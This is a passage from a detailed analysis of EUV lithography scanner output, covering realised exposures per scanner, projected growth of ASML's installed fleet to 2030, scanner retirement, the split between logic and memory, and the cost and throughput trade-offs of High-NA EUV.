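ASML does not seem to have published a later count. The alternative is to work backwards from the number of wafers that fabs produced. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm for the AI chips and other products of 2025. It divided TSMC's revenue from these nodes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. Because wafers take months to become chips, the estimate covers production from about September 2024 to August 2025.

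An N5-class wafer takes 14 or 15 exposures, and a 3 nm wafer takes 19 to 25. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* puts Nvidia's 4N and 4NP processes in the N5 class. If somewhat more than half of the wafers are N5-class, the average is about 16 to 18 exposures per wafer.

ASML had expected 0.7 million wafer starts a month in 2025 for logic at 7 nm and below, which leaves about 5 million wafers a year outside Epoch's range. Most are 7 nm class and take a handful of EUV exposures or none. The table uses four per wafer for these, as on N7+, and one more per wafer would add less than 4 million exposures to the total. For DRAM, ASML expected 1.7 million wafer starts a month, or 20 million a year. Many of these were older generations that don't use EUV. The table uses a range of a quarter to a half for the share that did, which is a guess and the largest source of error here.

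| Wafers | Millions | Exposures per wafer | Exposures (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 3 to 5 nm | 3.2–3.5 | 16–18 | 51–63 |
| Other logic with EUV | 1.3–3.8 | 4 | 5–15 |
| DRAM with EUV | 5–10 | 4–5 | 20–51 |
| Total | | | 76–129 |

fernandovd counts about 330 production scanners at the end of 2025, after 48 deliveries that year. In the middle of Epoch's period there would have been about 290. Dividing by that number gives 260,000 to 440,000 exposures per scanner, with a midpoint of 350,000. The range includes the 340,000 from ASML's count for 2022, which is reassuring, since the two methods share almost no data. (They could still both be low for today's purposes, because neither covers 2026.)

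At 1.64 million exposures each, the same 290 scanners would have made 476 million, four to six times the number the wafers needed. At Patel's 0.59 million, they would have made 171 million, which is also too high, but by much less. Even if all DRAM wafers in the world and all other logic wafers at 7 nm and below had taken five exposures each, the average would have been only about 650,000 per scanner, far below 1.64 million.

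This test uses the number of exposures the scanners actually made, which may be fewer than the maximum that sets the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, packaging and HBM, rather than scanners, were the main limits on the supply of AI chips in 2025. If fabs had more scanners than they needed, the average is low partly because the scanners didn't have enough work.

### Why scanners fall so far short of their ratings

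The first reason is the age of the machines. The 3800E began shipping only in 2024, so about four fifths of the scanners in use during Epoch's period were 3600Ds or older. If about 100 of them were 3400s, the fleet's average rating was around 157 wafers per hour, so 220 is too high a figure for the whole fleet. By the end of 2025 the average had risen to about 167. Even running at that speed for every hour of the year, the average scanner would make 1.46 million exposures, which is less than fernandovd's figure that already allows for downtime.

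Downtime of 10 to 15% reduces the figure from 157 to about 137. Doses above 30 mJ/cm² reduce it further. Judging by the 3400C, an average dose of 50 mJ/cm² might cut the speed by a quarter, leaving a little over 100. Dirty collectors and pellicles would add to the loss.

Some scanners also make few or no wafers for sale. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it and reassembles it at the customer's fab, where it needs further testing. Patel says this takes many months. If the delay is half a year, then at 48 deliveries a year about 24 scanners, or 8% of the fleet, are waiting to start at any time. Others are used in research centres or for processes that haven't reached production. If 15% of the fleet is not being used for production, the average falls to about 87 exposures an hour.

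That is still twice the realised 40. Some of the remaining difference comes from exposures that never show up in finished wafers. When a fab finds a misplaced pattern, it can strip off the resist and print the layer again with a second pass through the scanner. Test wafers and scrapped wafers also use scanner time. But ASML's count should include all of these passes, and it gives an equally low average, so they can't be the main explanation.

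Most of the rest was probably idle time. A fab has to install its scanners before it can fill them, and it may lack orders or enough of some other machine. The chip industry had a slump in 2023. By ASML's count, customers made 13 million exposures in the first quarter of 2023, the same as in an average quarter of 2022, although the number of scanners had grown by a fifth. ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* reports higher use of its systems at certain customers, which implies that those customers had spare capacity before.

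No chipmaker has published a breakdown, so the steps above rely on assumptions. If the average dose is nearer 80 mJ/cm² than 50, scanners were idle for less time and the fleet has less spare capacity. The weekly record on the 3600D is evidence against such a high dose, at least for some layers, because a scanner can't average 76% of its rated speed over a whole week if high doses halve its speed.

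### How much could fabs recover?

Idle time is the easiest part of the gap to close, since that takes only orders and enough of everything else in the fab. Two benchmarks come from real fabs. The 51 busy scanners of 2022 made at least 57 exposures an hour, or 36% of their rating if they were all 3600Ds, and the old planning rule implies 55%. At these rates, the fleet at the end of 2025 would average about 530,000 to 800,000 exposures per scanner a year, and a new 3800E would make between 700,000 and 1.1 million.

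By that estimate, fully loaded fabs could get 1.5 to 2.3 times as many exposures from their scanners as they did in 2025. They may have already made part of this gain, because demand for AI chips has been much stronger in 2026.

Upgrades can add a smaller amount. The 2023 slides list packages that bring the 3400 models to between 137 and 160 wafers per hour. ASML had also run a 3600D at 185 with a more reflective collector, though in its own factory, not in a fab. If every 3400 went to 150, every 3600D to 185 and every 3800E to 230, the rated capacity of the fleet at the end of 2025 would rise by about 12%, equivalent to adding 40 scanners. Live in the Future also gets a gain of 40 scanners, but it assumes the whole fleet goes from 200 to 230, and most of the machines have never been near 200. Some of the older scanners have surely been upgraded by now, so the remaining gain is smaller.

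Chipmakers are spending heavily on such improvements. ASML (2026) forecast €3.7 billion in revenue for a single quarter from servicing and upgrading installed machines, and said upgrades were the main reason for the increase. The same business brought in €8.2 billion in all of 2025. Both figures include DUV machines, so we can't tell from them how much EUV capacity customers gained.

The losses from installation and development will continue as long as the industry keeps adding scanners and introducing new nodes. Lower doses would allow more exposures, but they would require more sensitive resists, and smaller features tend to need higher doses. For the fleet at the end of 2025, a sensible ceiling is 0.5 to 0.8 million exposures per scanner per year. Patel's 0.59 million falls within that range, and 1.64 million is two to three times too high.

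The range should rise as fabs install faster machines. If fabs keep running scanners at 55% of their rated speed, one rated at 260 wafers per hour would make 1.25 million exposures a year, and one rated at 330 would make 1.6 million. fernandovd's figure could then be about right for a new scanner in the early 2030s, but not for the whole fleet, which would still include hundreds of older machines.

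## How fast can wafer capacity grow when scanner deliveries are limited?

ASML's delivery plans would let the number of EUV scanners grow by 20 to 23% a year from 2026 to 2028. New scanners are faster than old ones, but the number of exposures per leading-edge wafer rises every year. The two effects nearly cancel, so wafer capacity can grow about as fast as the number of scanners. After 2028, growth slows unless ASML raises its output again.

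### The stock equation

Each year chipmakers receive new scanners and may retire some old ones:

N(next year) = N(this year) × (1 − r) + D

N is the installed base at the end of the year, r is the fraction of scanners that leave service during the next year, and D is the number delivered in that year. The growth rate of the installed base is therefore

growth in scanners = D / N − r

With 400 scanners, 80 deliveries and 2% retirement, the fleet grows by 18%.

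Exposure capacity grows faster than the fleet if the new scanners are faster than the average old one, or if fabs upgrade the machines they have. Leaving out retirement,

growth in exposures = (D / N) × (speed of new scanners / average speed of the fleet) + gain from upgrades

Dividing the growth factor for exposures by the growth factor for exposures per wafer then gives the growth factor for wafers.

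### How many scanners are there?

Estimates of the number of EUV scanners installed by the end of 2025 range from 250 to 330. ASML's 2023 conference slides imply that it had shipped about 181 by the end of 2022. ASML's *Financial performance* lists another 44 for 2024 and 48 for 2025, which brings the total to 273 without 2023. If 2023 deliveries were between 2024's 44 and 2022's 54, the total is 317 to 327.

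fernandovd's count of 330 is therefore about right, and 250 is too low for the number shipped. It could still be a fair estimate of the scanners that print wafers for sale. If 15% of the fleet is being installed or used for development, as the previous section assumed, about 280 are left.

An error in the installed base affects both the level and the growth rate of estimated capacity, while a constant error in exposures per scanner affects only the level. Deliveries are known in absolute numbers, so the 65 new machines in 2026 add 20% to a base of 330 scanners but would add 26% to a base of 250.

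### What ASML plans to deliver

The 48 EUV scanners of 2025 included four High-NA machines. ASML's plans for later years cover only Low-NA machines, so the comparable 2025 figure is 44.

ASML has raised its plans repeatedly in 2026. In January, management told analysts that EUV shipments for the year would depend mainly on how quickly customers built new fabs and brought them into production, according to a transcript of the call, StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By the first-quarter results, the plan was at least 60 Low-NA scanners (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In July, ASML (2026) raised this to about 65, planned 30% more capacity for 2027, and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028.

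That works out at about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The 2027 figure is much firmer. ASML (2026) said in its prepared remarks that month that orders nearly covered 2027 and that it had received a significant number for 2028. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief financial officer Roger Dassen confirmed during questions that the company did not yet have orders for 110.

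By October ASML no longer expected its planned output in 2027 and 2028 to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company is looking for ways to build more than 110 scanners in 2028 but has published no new target. A dozen extra scanners would make the fleet at the end of that year 2% larger, at 602 instead of 590.

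ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July that the company could achieve the increases up to 110 in its existing clean rooms. According to StatementDog's transcript, ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the assembly bays and shortening the time each scanner spends there, and it wants its suppliers to do the same.

Suppliers can't always respond quickly, though. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss, which makes its optics, to prepare for far fewer immersion DUV scanners than customers ended up wanting, and deliveries of those scanners were low in the first half of 2026.

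The plan for 2026 looks achievable. ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter, a pace of 68 a year, while the plan implies 69 or 70, including four or five High-NA machines. If sales were slower in the first half, they will have to be faster in the fourth quarter. ASML forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of €14.2 to €15.2 billion, up from €11.7 billion in the third, which is consistent with faster scanner sales.

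ASML has not published a plan for 2029 or 2030, although customers have expressed interest in ordering for both years. The main case below keeps deliveries at 110 scanners a year. In a faster case, deliveries keep growing 30% a year, reaching 143 in 2029 and 186 in 2030. In a slower case, they never exceed 85 a year.

### Wafer capacity to 2030

The table starts from 330 scanners and assumes that chipmakers retire none. The last three columns are indexed to 100 at the end of 2025, and the percentages in brackets are growth over the previous year.

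| End of year | Deliveries | Scanners | Exposure capacity, no upgrades | Exposure capacity, with upgrades | Logic wafers, with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 330 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2026 | 65 | 395 (+20%) | 125 (+25%) | 129 (+29%) | 121 (+21%) |
| 2027 | 85 | 480 (+22%) | 161 (+29%) | 169 (+31%) | 149 (+23%) |
| 2028 | 110 | 590 (+23%) | 213 (+32%) | 225 (+33%) | 186 (+25%) |
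| 2029 | 110 | 700 (+19%) | 265 (+24%) | 277 (+23%) | 215 (+15%) |
| 2030 | 110 | 810 (+16%) | 317 (+20%) | 329 (+19%) | 239 (+11%) |

Over the five years, the number of scanners grows by an average of 19.7% a year and the number of wafers by 19.1%. The delivery figures after 2026 are Low-NA plans that ASML may change, and the figures for 2029 and 2030 are assumptions.

The exposure columns weight each scanner by its rated speed. The fleet averaged about 167 wafers per hour at the end of 2025. For the machines delivered since then, the best guide is a remark by Dassen in July. He expected the scanners shipped in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026. (This compares one year's shipments with another's. The whole fleet's capacity grows by only 29% in 2027 before upgrades.)

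Since the number of machines rises by 30%, each has to be about 12% faster on average. That fits what ASML has disclosed about the models. In 2026 it is still selling a number of 3600Ds, which process 160 wafers per hour, but by 2027 it will have almost none left. Most of the machines it sells that year will be 3800Es, which process 230 wafers per hour, along with a smaller number of 3800Fs, which process 260. If a fifth are 3800Fs, the average is 236 wafers per hour for 2027 and about 212 for 2026. The table uses these two figures, then 260 from 2028 onwards.

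The table also assumes that fabs use the same fraction of their rated capacity every year. Actual output could grow faster than the table shows for a year or two, because the average scanner had a lot of idle time in 2025 and fabs can run their scanners more.

### Upgrades

Upgrading every scanner in the 2025 fleet to the fastest available configuration would add about 12% to its rated capacity, as calculated in the previous section. The table spreads this gain evenly over 2026, 2027 and 2028. This raises growth in exposures by four percentage points in 2026, two in 2027 and less than one in 2028. By 2030 the upgraded fleet has only 4% more capacity than a fleet without upgrades, because most of its scanners were already fast when delivered.

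Upgrades are popular because they are quick and need no extra floor space. ASML (2026) attributes €300 million of unexpected service and upgrade sales in the second quarter to customers seeking higher productivity. In the third quarter, these sales were about €400 million above forecast, according to Tom's Hardware.

Fouquet said in July that ASML offered upgrades for every version of its Low-NA scanners and planned new upgrades for 2027 and 2028. If those bring large gains, 12% is too low. But upgrades would raise the long-run growth rate only if fabs kept finding gains of that size every few years, and the table shows how quickly the effect of a single round fades.

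### Rising exposure counts

The last column divides exposure capacity by ASML's forecast of exposures per wafer for advanced logic, using the midpoints of 20 in 2025 and 27.5 in 2030. This increase reduces the number of wafers the fleet can process in 2030 by more than a quarter.

Across the forecast range, wafer capacity grows by almost 23% a year if the average rises from 21 exposures to 25, but by just under 16% a year if it rises from 19 to 30. This gap is wider than the one between the slower and faster delivery cases.

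The column gives the number of logic wafers the scanners could process if logic kept a constant share of all exposures. It does not account for improvements in the chips.

### Why growth slows when deliveries are constant

If ASML delivers 110 scanners every year, the fleet's percentage growth slows as the fleet gets larger. Those deliveries would add 23% to the 480 scanners in place at the end of 2027, 19% to the 590 in place a year later and 16% to the 700 in place the year after that.

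Growth of the EUV fleet has already slowed, mainly because the fleet got larger. In 2022 ASML delivered about 54 scanners, which expanded a fleet of 127 by 43%. In 2025 it delivered 48, which expanded a fleet of about 282 by 17%. Deliveries were only 11% lower than in 2022, but the growth rate had fallen by more than half.

By the same arithmetic, the fleet now grows more slowly than deliveries. Deliveries rise by about 30% a year in 2027 and 2028, but each year's machines add to a stock that ASML built up over many years of smaller deliveries. To grow by 30% a year from 330, the fleet would need 99 new scanners in 2026, 129 in 2027 and 167 in 2028, and ASML plans to deliver about two thirds of that.

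If deliveries kept growing by 30% a year, as in the faster case, the fleet's growth would rise gradually toward that rate, reaching 24% in 2029 and 25% in 2030. It would approach 30% only once the older scanners, which were added slowly, were few compared with the newer ones. In the slower case, with 85 deliveries a year from 2027 on, the fleet's growth falls to 13% by 2030.

If deliveries (D) and the retirement rate (r) stay constant, the fleet (N) stops growing when D = r × N, because new scanners then only replace retired ones. With 110 deliveries and 5% retirement, that happens at 2,200 scanners, far above any fleet size in the table.

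### How long do scanners last?

EUV scanners have been in volume production only since 2018, so nobody knows yet how long they last. Judging by the 2023 slides, customers had received about 85 scanners by the end of 2020 and half of the end-2025 fleet by autumn 2022, so half the machines in that fleet were at most slightly over three years old.

ASML's record with older products suggests that few EUV scanners will be retired soon. About 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If the average system was sold about ten years ago, only about 0.5% have left service each year. EUV scanners are more complicated and more expensive to run, so they may be retired at a higher rate. But chipmakers that are asking about deliveries in 2029 and 2030 have little reason to scrap a working scanner.

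ASML also buys back and refurbishes old machines. It sold 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. It doesn't say whether any were EUV scanners, and most were probably simpler machines. Moving a used scanner from one fab to another doesn't add to the installed base.

A scanner can become unsuitable for the newest chips long before it wears out, because smaller features require better overlay, which is how accurately the scanner aligns each layer with the one below. Newer scanners have better overlay and are faster. A fab can keep an older machine for less critical layers, or leave it at an older node where it is still accurate enough.

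In practice chipmakers seem to do the latter. Fouquet said that new scanners were going to 2 nm and later to 1.4 nm, while many of the upgrades were for earlier nodes. Those nodes still need plenty of scanner capacity, since customers are expanding production at 3, 4 and 5 nm for AI chips. But if demand shifted quickly to 2 nm and below, counting the whole installed base would overstate the capacity available for those chips. There seem to be no public figures on how many layers of a 2 nm chip an old scanner can print. If only the 3800E and later models were suitable, a little more than half of the fleet at the end of 2028 would qualify.

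The next table gives the number of scanners at the end of 2030, with the average yearly growth since 2025 in brackets.

| Deliveries | No retirement | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 a year from 2027 | 735 (17%) | 624 (14%) | 530 (10%) |
| 110 a year from 2028 | 810 (20%) | 695 (16%) | 598 (13%) |
| 30% more every year after 2028 | 919 (23%) | 802 (19%) | 703 (16%) |

The higher retirement rates are hard to believe before 2030. In the main case, a 10% rate means chipmakers scrap about 212 scanners in five years. That is more than ASML had shipped by the end of 2022, so they would have to scrap machines as young as seven years old. At a 5% rate, they scrap about 115, roughly every scanner delivered before late 2021. The 5% rate is possible, but only if EUV scanners last about ten years and chipmakers don't refurbish them.

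Capacity would also fall by a smaller percentage than the number of scanners if the oldest were retired first. The 115 scanners are 14% of the main-case fleet in 2030 but only about 9% of its rated capacity, since most of them would be slow 3400s. Zero retirement is a reasonable assumption for forecasts to 2030, with 5% as a pessimistic alternative. It would be a poor assumption for the late 2030s, when the large deliveries of this decade reach the same age.

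### From delivery to finished chips

If installation and testing take half a year, a scanner delivered in the middle of 2028 starts production at the beginning of 2029. Other 2028 deliveries start earlier or later, so the fleet at the end of one year roughly equals the average number of scanners working during the next. Each row of the wafer table therefore best represents production capacity in the following year.

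Finished chips come up to six months after that. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that chips from a new production line reach stores more than a year after the scanner is delivered. A scanner added to a running line may be useful sooner, and an upgrade even sooner. Memory makers face a longer wait for some of their expansion. ASML expects its customers' planned, very large DRAM fabs to open in phases over several years.

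Because of this lag, scanners delivered in 2030 will contribute almost nothing to the chips finished that year, and those delivered in 2029 will contribute only part of a year's output. Assumptions about deliveries after 2028 therefore matter less to a 2030 forecast than they appear to in the table. If ASML delivered 143 scanners in 2029 instead of 110, the fleet at the end of that year would be 5% larger. With the one-year shift applied to the table, wafer capacity grows about 21% a year from 2026 to 2030.

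### Logic and memory

The new scanners may not bring equal growth to logic and memory makers. Memory accounted for 34% of ASML's system sales by value in 2025, 49% in the second quarter of 2026 and 46% in the third. For 2026 as a whole, ASML expects system sales to grow by more than 75% for memory and more than 25% for advanced logic at foundries.

These figures include DUV machines, so we can't use them to work out where the EUV scanners went. Suppose that memory makers had 38% of the EUV fleet at the end of 2025, in line with their estimated share of exposures, and that they receive half of all deliveries from 2026 to 2028. Their fleet would grow from about 125 scanners to 255, or 27% a year. Logic makers' fleet would grow from 205 to 335, or 18% a year, and the total fleet would grow by 21% a year.

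If speed improves equally for both groups, leading-edge logic wafer capacity would then grow by about 19% a year through 2028 instead of 23%. DRAM capacity would grow by about 23% a year, even though the average number of EUV exposures per DRAM wafer rises by 11% a year at the midpoint of ASML's forecast.

Memory makers will still use some of their scanners to make HBM for AI chips, but they can also use them to make DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs. Dassen said in July that DDR prices were extremely strong and that customers had recently shifted some production between HBM and DDR.

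## Does High-NA EUV raise or lower wafer output?

A High-NA scanner raises wafer output if each of its exposures replaces at least two Low-NA exposures and ASML doesn't have to give up two Low-NA scanners to build it. But chipmakers will own so few High-NA scanners before 2030 that total capacity will probably rise or fall by less than 10% as a result. AI processors benefit less than most other chips because many of their dies are too large for the High-NA field.

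### Half the field

More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* explains that optics with a larger numerical aperture can print finer detail because they collect light from a wider range of angles. By the Rayleigh formula, raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest printable feature by a factor of 1.67. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* lists a resolution of 8 nm, compared with 13 nm for Low-NA, and a transistor density up to 2.9 times as high.

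EUV masks are mirrors, so light arrives and leaves on the same side. At 0.55 NA, the wider range of angles would make the incoming and reflected beams overlap. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*, High-NA optics avoid this by shrinking the pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. A standard 6-inch mask then covers 26 by 16.5 mm on the wafer (429 mm²) instead of 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²).

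ASML could have kept the full field by using larger masks. Patel and colleagues explain that this would have meant rebuilding much of the mask industry, whose equipment handles only the 6-inch format, and that chipmakers preferred the smaller field.

Because High-NA halves the field, the scanner has to print about 192 fields per wafer instead of 96, and its stages have to step, brake and accelerate twice as often. The mask stage also has to move eight times as fast as the wafer during a scan, instead of four times. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, estimates that halving the field could cut throughput by as much as 40%. More light would help little, because much of the loss comes from moving between fields, so ASML gave the High-NA machines faster stages. The current EXE:5200B spends about 0.11 seconds on each half field at its rated speed, while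 a Low-NA 3800E spends 0.17 seconds on a full one.

### Dies that don't fit

The largest processors from Nvidia and Google measure about 800 mm², according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. That is nearly twice the area of the High-NA field. Their designers can split them into smaller dies. Otherwise the fab has to print each half of the die from a separate mask and join the patterns in the middle, which is called stitching.

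Stitching requires very accurate alignment. Zachary Levinson of the design-software company Synopsys estimates that a 2 nm misalignment between the masks changes the size of features at the seam by at least 10%. Designers can keep circuits away from the seam, but in the worst case this lowers the chip's maximum frequency by 3% and raises its power use by 3%. A Synopsys team cut the modelled performance loss to about 0.2%, with an area penalty below 0.5%, by sending fewer wires across the seam. SemiAnalysis reports that High-NA exposures can align with Low-NA ones to within 0.6 nm, and that Intel and ASML consider this accurate enough to stitch without a penalty.

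That claim can't refer to throughput. *The two-mask stage scanner for High-NA EUV lithography* (2024) explains that changing masks takes time, so a fab prints the first half on many wafers before it switches to the second mask. Every wafer then has to go through the machine again. According to the roadmap that Tom's Hardware published, the EXE:5200B processes 175 wafers per hour without stitching and 135 with it, while the older EXE:5000 processes 110 without stitching and 75 with it.

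The relevant speed for a large AI die is therefore 135 wafers per hour. DRAM dies are much smaller than the half field, so memory makers can run scanners at the full 175.

ASML and TSMC want to restore the full field with 12-inch masks. ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, expects the new masks to make High-NA scanners 40% more productive, according to TNW. But the companies plan a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033 (ASML, 2026).

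### Throughput at the same dose

The rated speeds of High-NA and Low-NA scanners aren't directly comparable, because ASML quotes High-NA throughput at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and Low-NA throughput at 30 mJ/cm². At equal dose, High-NA throughput looks better relative to Low-NA than it does in the rated speeds.

ASML's 2021 roadmap slides, *High-NA EUV Lithography Exposure Tool*, list planned speeds for the EXE:5000 of 185 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 150 at 30 mJ/cm². These equal 19.5 and 24.0 seconds per wafer, so each additional 10 mJ/cm² adds about 4.5 seconds. At that rate, a wafer would take 33.1 seconds at 50 mJ/cm². That is 109 wafers per hour, almost exactly the current rating of 110, so the straight-line conversion seems to work, at least for this machine.

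ASML publishes only one throughput rating for the 3800E, but two for the older 3400C. Those two imply that 62% of the 3400C's time per wafer at 30 mJ/cm² depends on the dose. If the same is true of the 3800E, it would process about 156 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm². The true figure may be somewhat higher because the 3800E has a stronger source.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm² |
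|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E (Low-NA) | 220 | about 156 |
| EXE:5000 (High-NA) | 150 | 110 |
| EXE:5200B (High-NA) | about 240 | 175 |
| EXE:5200B, stitched | – | 135 |

The estimate of 240 for the EXE:5200B assumes that its speed depends on dose in the same way as the EXE:5000's. It is consistent with the planned figure of more than 220 in the 2021 slides.

### Scanner time per layer

The next table compares the time for one exposure on an EXE:5200B with the time for one, two or three exposures on a 3800E.

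| Basis | Against one Low-NA exposure | Against two | Against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted rates | 26% more | 37% less | 58% less |
| Quoted rates, stitched | 63% more | 19% less | 46% less |
| Both at 50 mJ/cm² | 11% less | 55% less | 70% less |
| Both at 50 mJ/cm², stitched | 15% more | 42% less | 62% less |

The fairer basis for comparison depends on the layer. If a single Low-NA exposure can print the layer, both machines need similar doses because they print the same features. If the layer needs double patterning, each Low-NA exposure can use a lower dose. Two exposures at 20 mJ/cm² each on a 3800E would take about 26 seconds if the stages could keep up, the same time as one stitched High-NA exposure at 50 mJ/cm².

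High-NA might also need less light, since ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* claims that the scanner's 40% higher contrast lets chipmakers lower the dose. Fabs don't publish their doses, so the calculations below use the quoted rates as a reasonable compromise for double-patterned layers.

### Saving time at a higher cost

In 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that a High-NA exposure would cost more than Low-NA double patterning at every node from 3 nm to about 1 nm. In their model, the cost gap closes only in the 2030s, when chipmakers stack transistors instead of shrinking them and the required dose stops rising.

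High-NA can save scanner time and still cost more. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a High-NA EXE:5200B at about $380 million and that of a Low-NA 3800E at $180 million. At the quoted throughputs, one High-NA exposure takes 37% less time than two Low-NA exposures, but at these prices its scanner capital cost is 33% higher. Compared with three Low-NA exposures, its capital cost is 11% lower without stitching and 15% higher with it.

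This comparison leaves out the other steps that multi-patterning requires. Intel showed a pattern for its 14A node that takes either one High-NA exposure or three Low-NA exposures with about 40 process steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node*. Intel's Steven Carson claims High-NA can cut the number of steps by a factor of four (SPIE's *Turning another EUVL resolution knob* (2025)). Intel makes a good case for High-NA where Low-NA would need three exposures, but it did not specify whether its comparison covered a full-size field, which High-NA has to print in two parts.

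On ASML's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst raised TSMC's complaint about the cost of High-NA. Fouquet replied that High-NA would be cheaper than Low-NA multi-patterning once the machines were as mature as Low-NA scanners, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The machines are not yet that mature. Rallies' *ASML's $400 Million EUV Machines Ready as Intel Plans Multi-Year Integration* reports an uptime of about 80%, with a target of 90% by the end of 2026. At 80%, a scanner makes 11% fewer exposures than at 90%.

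### Adoption plans

Intel is the only company using High-NA in volume production. It uses High-NA to print specific layers of some 18A laptop processors, and can print the same layers on Low-NA machines with matching yields (ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026)). By September, Intel had processed more than a million High-NA wafers, including those for testing and research (ASML (2026)). Three average Low-NA scanners make about that many exposures in a year.

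Intel is increasing the number of High-NA layers, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Bits&Chips expects 14A, the first node Intel designed with High-NA in mind, to be in high-volume production in 2028. Intel has kept a Low-NA version of 14A, which customers can use without changing their designs.

Samsung plans to use High-NA for DRAM by 2028 (ASML (2026)), and SK hynix is aiming for the same year. TSMC, which waited longest, will make its A13 and A12 nodes without High-NA in 2029 and start using it in volume in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first node.

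None of these companies has published how many layers it will move to High-NA. TSMC expects its number to rise as transistors become more complex. In 2024, ASML forecast that the average advanced logic wafer would have four to six High-NA exposures in 2030. That now looks too high, because TSMC makes most of these wafers and will only just have started using High-NA by then. For wafers that use High-NA, two to five layers is a plausible range.

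### Does a High-NA scanner displace Low-NA scanners?

ASML has not published how many Low-NA scanners it could build with the resources used for one High-NA machine. In July, Fouquet told analysts that ASML allocates factory space across all its products according to demand. High-NA and Low-NA machines therefore compete for space, at least in principle, though Fouquet said ASML was not sacrificing High-NA supply to build more Low-NA machines.

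The 3800E and the High-NA machines also use the same bottom module, which contains the wafer handler and stages, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel reports that assembling an EXE:5200B on site takes 250 engineers and six months. Some of those engineers could presumably install Low-NA scanners instead.

The optics are harder to assess. Dassen said in July that the 3600D used its own optics from Zeiss and that ASML would stop building the model when these ran out. Zeiss evidently makes different optics for different models, so ASML can't simply move a finished set between them. Zeiss might still share staff or equipment between models, but no public figures show how much.

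In the absence of a known ratio, we can calculate how much displacement would cancel the benefit. If each High-NA exposure replaces two Low-NA exposures, an EXE:5200B does the work of

2 × 175 / 220 = 1.6

If each High-NA exposure replaces two Low-NA exposures, one EXE:5200B can replace 1.6 NXE:3800Es. If each replaces three, it can replace 2.4. Stitching lowers these figures to 1.2 and 1.8. Total wafer output rises only if ASML gives up fewer 3800Es to build an EXE:5200B than that machine can replace. An EXE:5200B costs about as much as two 3800Es, which suggests two as a pessimistic estimate of the number given up. The actual number is probably lower, because the price also covers development.

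On a layer that a Low-NA scanner can print in one exposure, a High-NA scanner provides only as much output as 0.8 of a 3800E. Some of Intel's 18A layers may be of this kind. Printing them with High-NA still raises Intel's output, because Intel bought its High-NA scanners for development and would not otherwise have used them for production.

### Net change in wafers

Suppose that a 2 nm class or 14A wafer needs 25 exposures when a fab uses only Low-NA, a figure within the range of published guesses. If the fab moves m layers to High-NA, each High-NA exposure replaces k Low-NA exposures, and each High-NA scanner displaces d Low-NA scanners, then

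wafers relative to Low-NA only = 25 / (25 − k × m + 1.26 × d × m)

The factor 1.26 is the time for a High-NA exposure divided by the time for a Low-NA one. The formula assumes the fab has exactly as many High-NA scanners as it needs and that both scanner types have the same uptime.

| High-NA layers | Replacing 2 exposures each: none displaced | 1 displaced | 2 displaced | Replacing 3 each: none displaced | 1 displaced | 2 displaced |
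|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +19% | +6% | −4% | +32% | +16% | +4% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% | −6% | +56% | +26% | +6% |
| 4 | +47% | +13% | −8% | +92% | +39% | +8% |
| 5 | +67% | +17% | −9% | +150% | +54% | +11% |

The gains without displacement are large because they come from additional machines. If four High-NA layers each replace two Low-NA exposures, the fab needs 30 High-NA scanners for every 100 Low-NA ones. Another reason the 150% gain is unrealistic is that five layers would have to account for 15 of the 25 exposures.

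Stitching lowers wafer output for large dies. If each High-NA exposure replaces two low-NA exposures and each High-NA scanner displaces one low-NA scanner, the output gain from using High-NA on two to five layers falls to between 3% and 8%. If each High-NA scanner displaces two low-NA scanners, output drops by 9% to 20%.

ASML can't build High-NA scanners fast enough for the industry to see changes of this size soon. The first EXE:5200B, shipped in 2025, was only the sixth High-NA machine ASML had completed, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*. At the recent rate of four or five a year, chipmakers will have a dozen or so by the end of 2026. In early 2024, ASML planned to deliver 20 a year by 2028, a target that Patel and colleagues had already called impossible.

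Suppose that at the end of 2028 there are 30 High-NA scanners and roughly 590 Low-NA scanners, and that each High-NA exposure replaces two Low-NA exposures. If the High-NA scanners displace no Low-NA scanners, they add the equivalent of 48 Low-NA scanners, or 8%. If each displaces one Low-NA scanner, the net gain is 3%, and if each displaces two, there is a 2% loss. If all the wafers need stitching, these figures become a 6% gain, a 1% gain and a 4% loss. A forecast of total wafer capacity to 2030 can therefore omit High-NA without much error.

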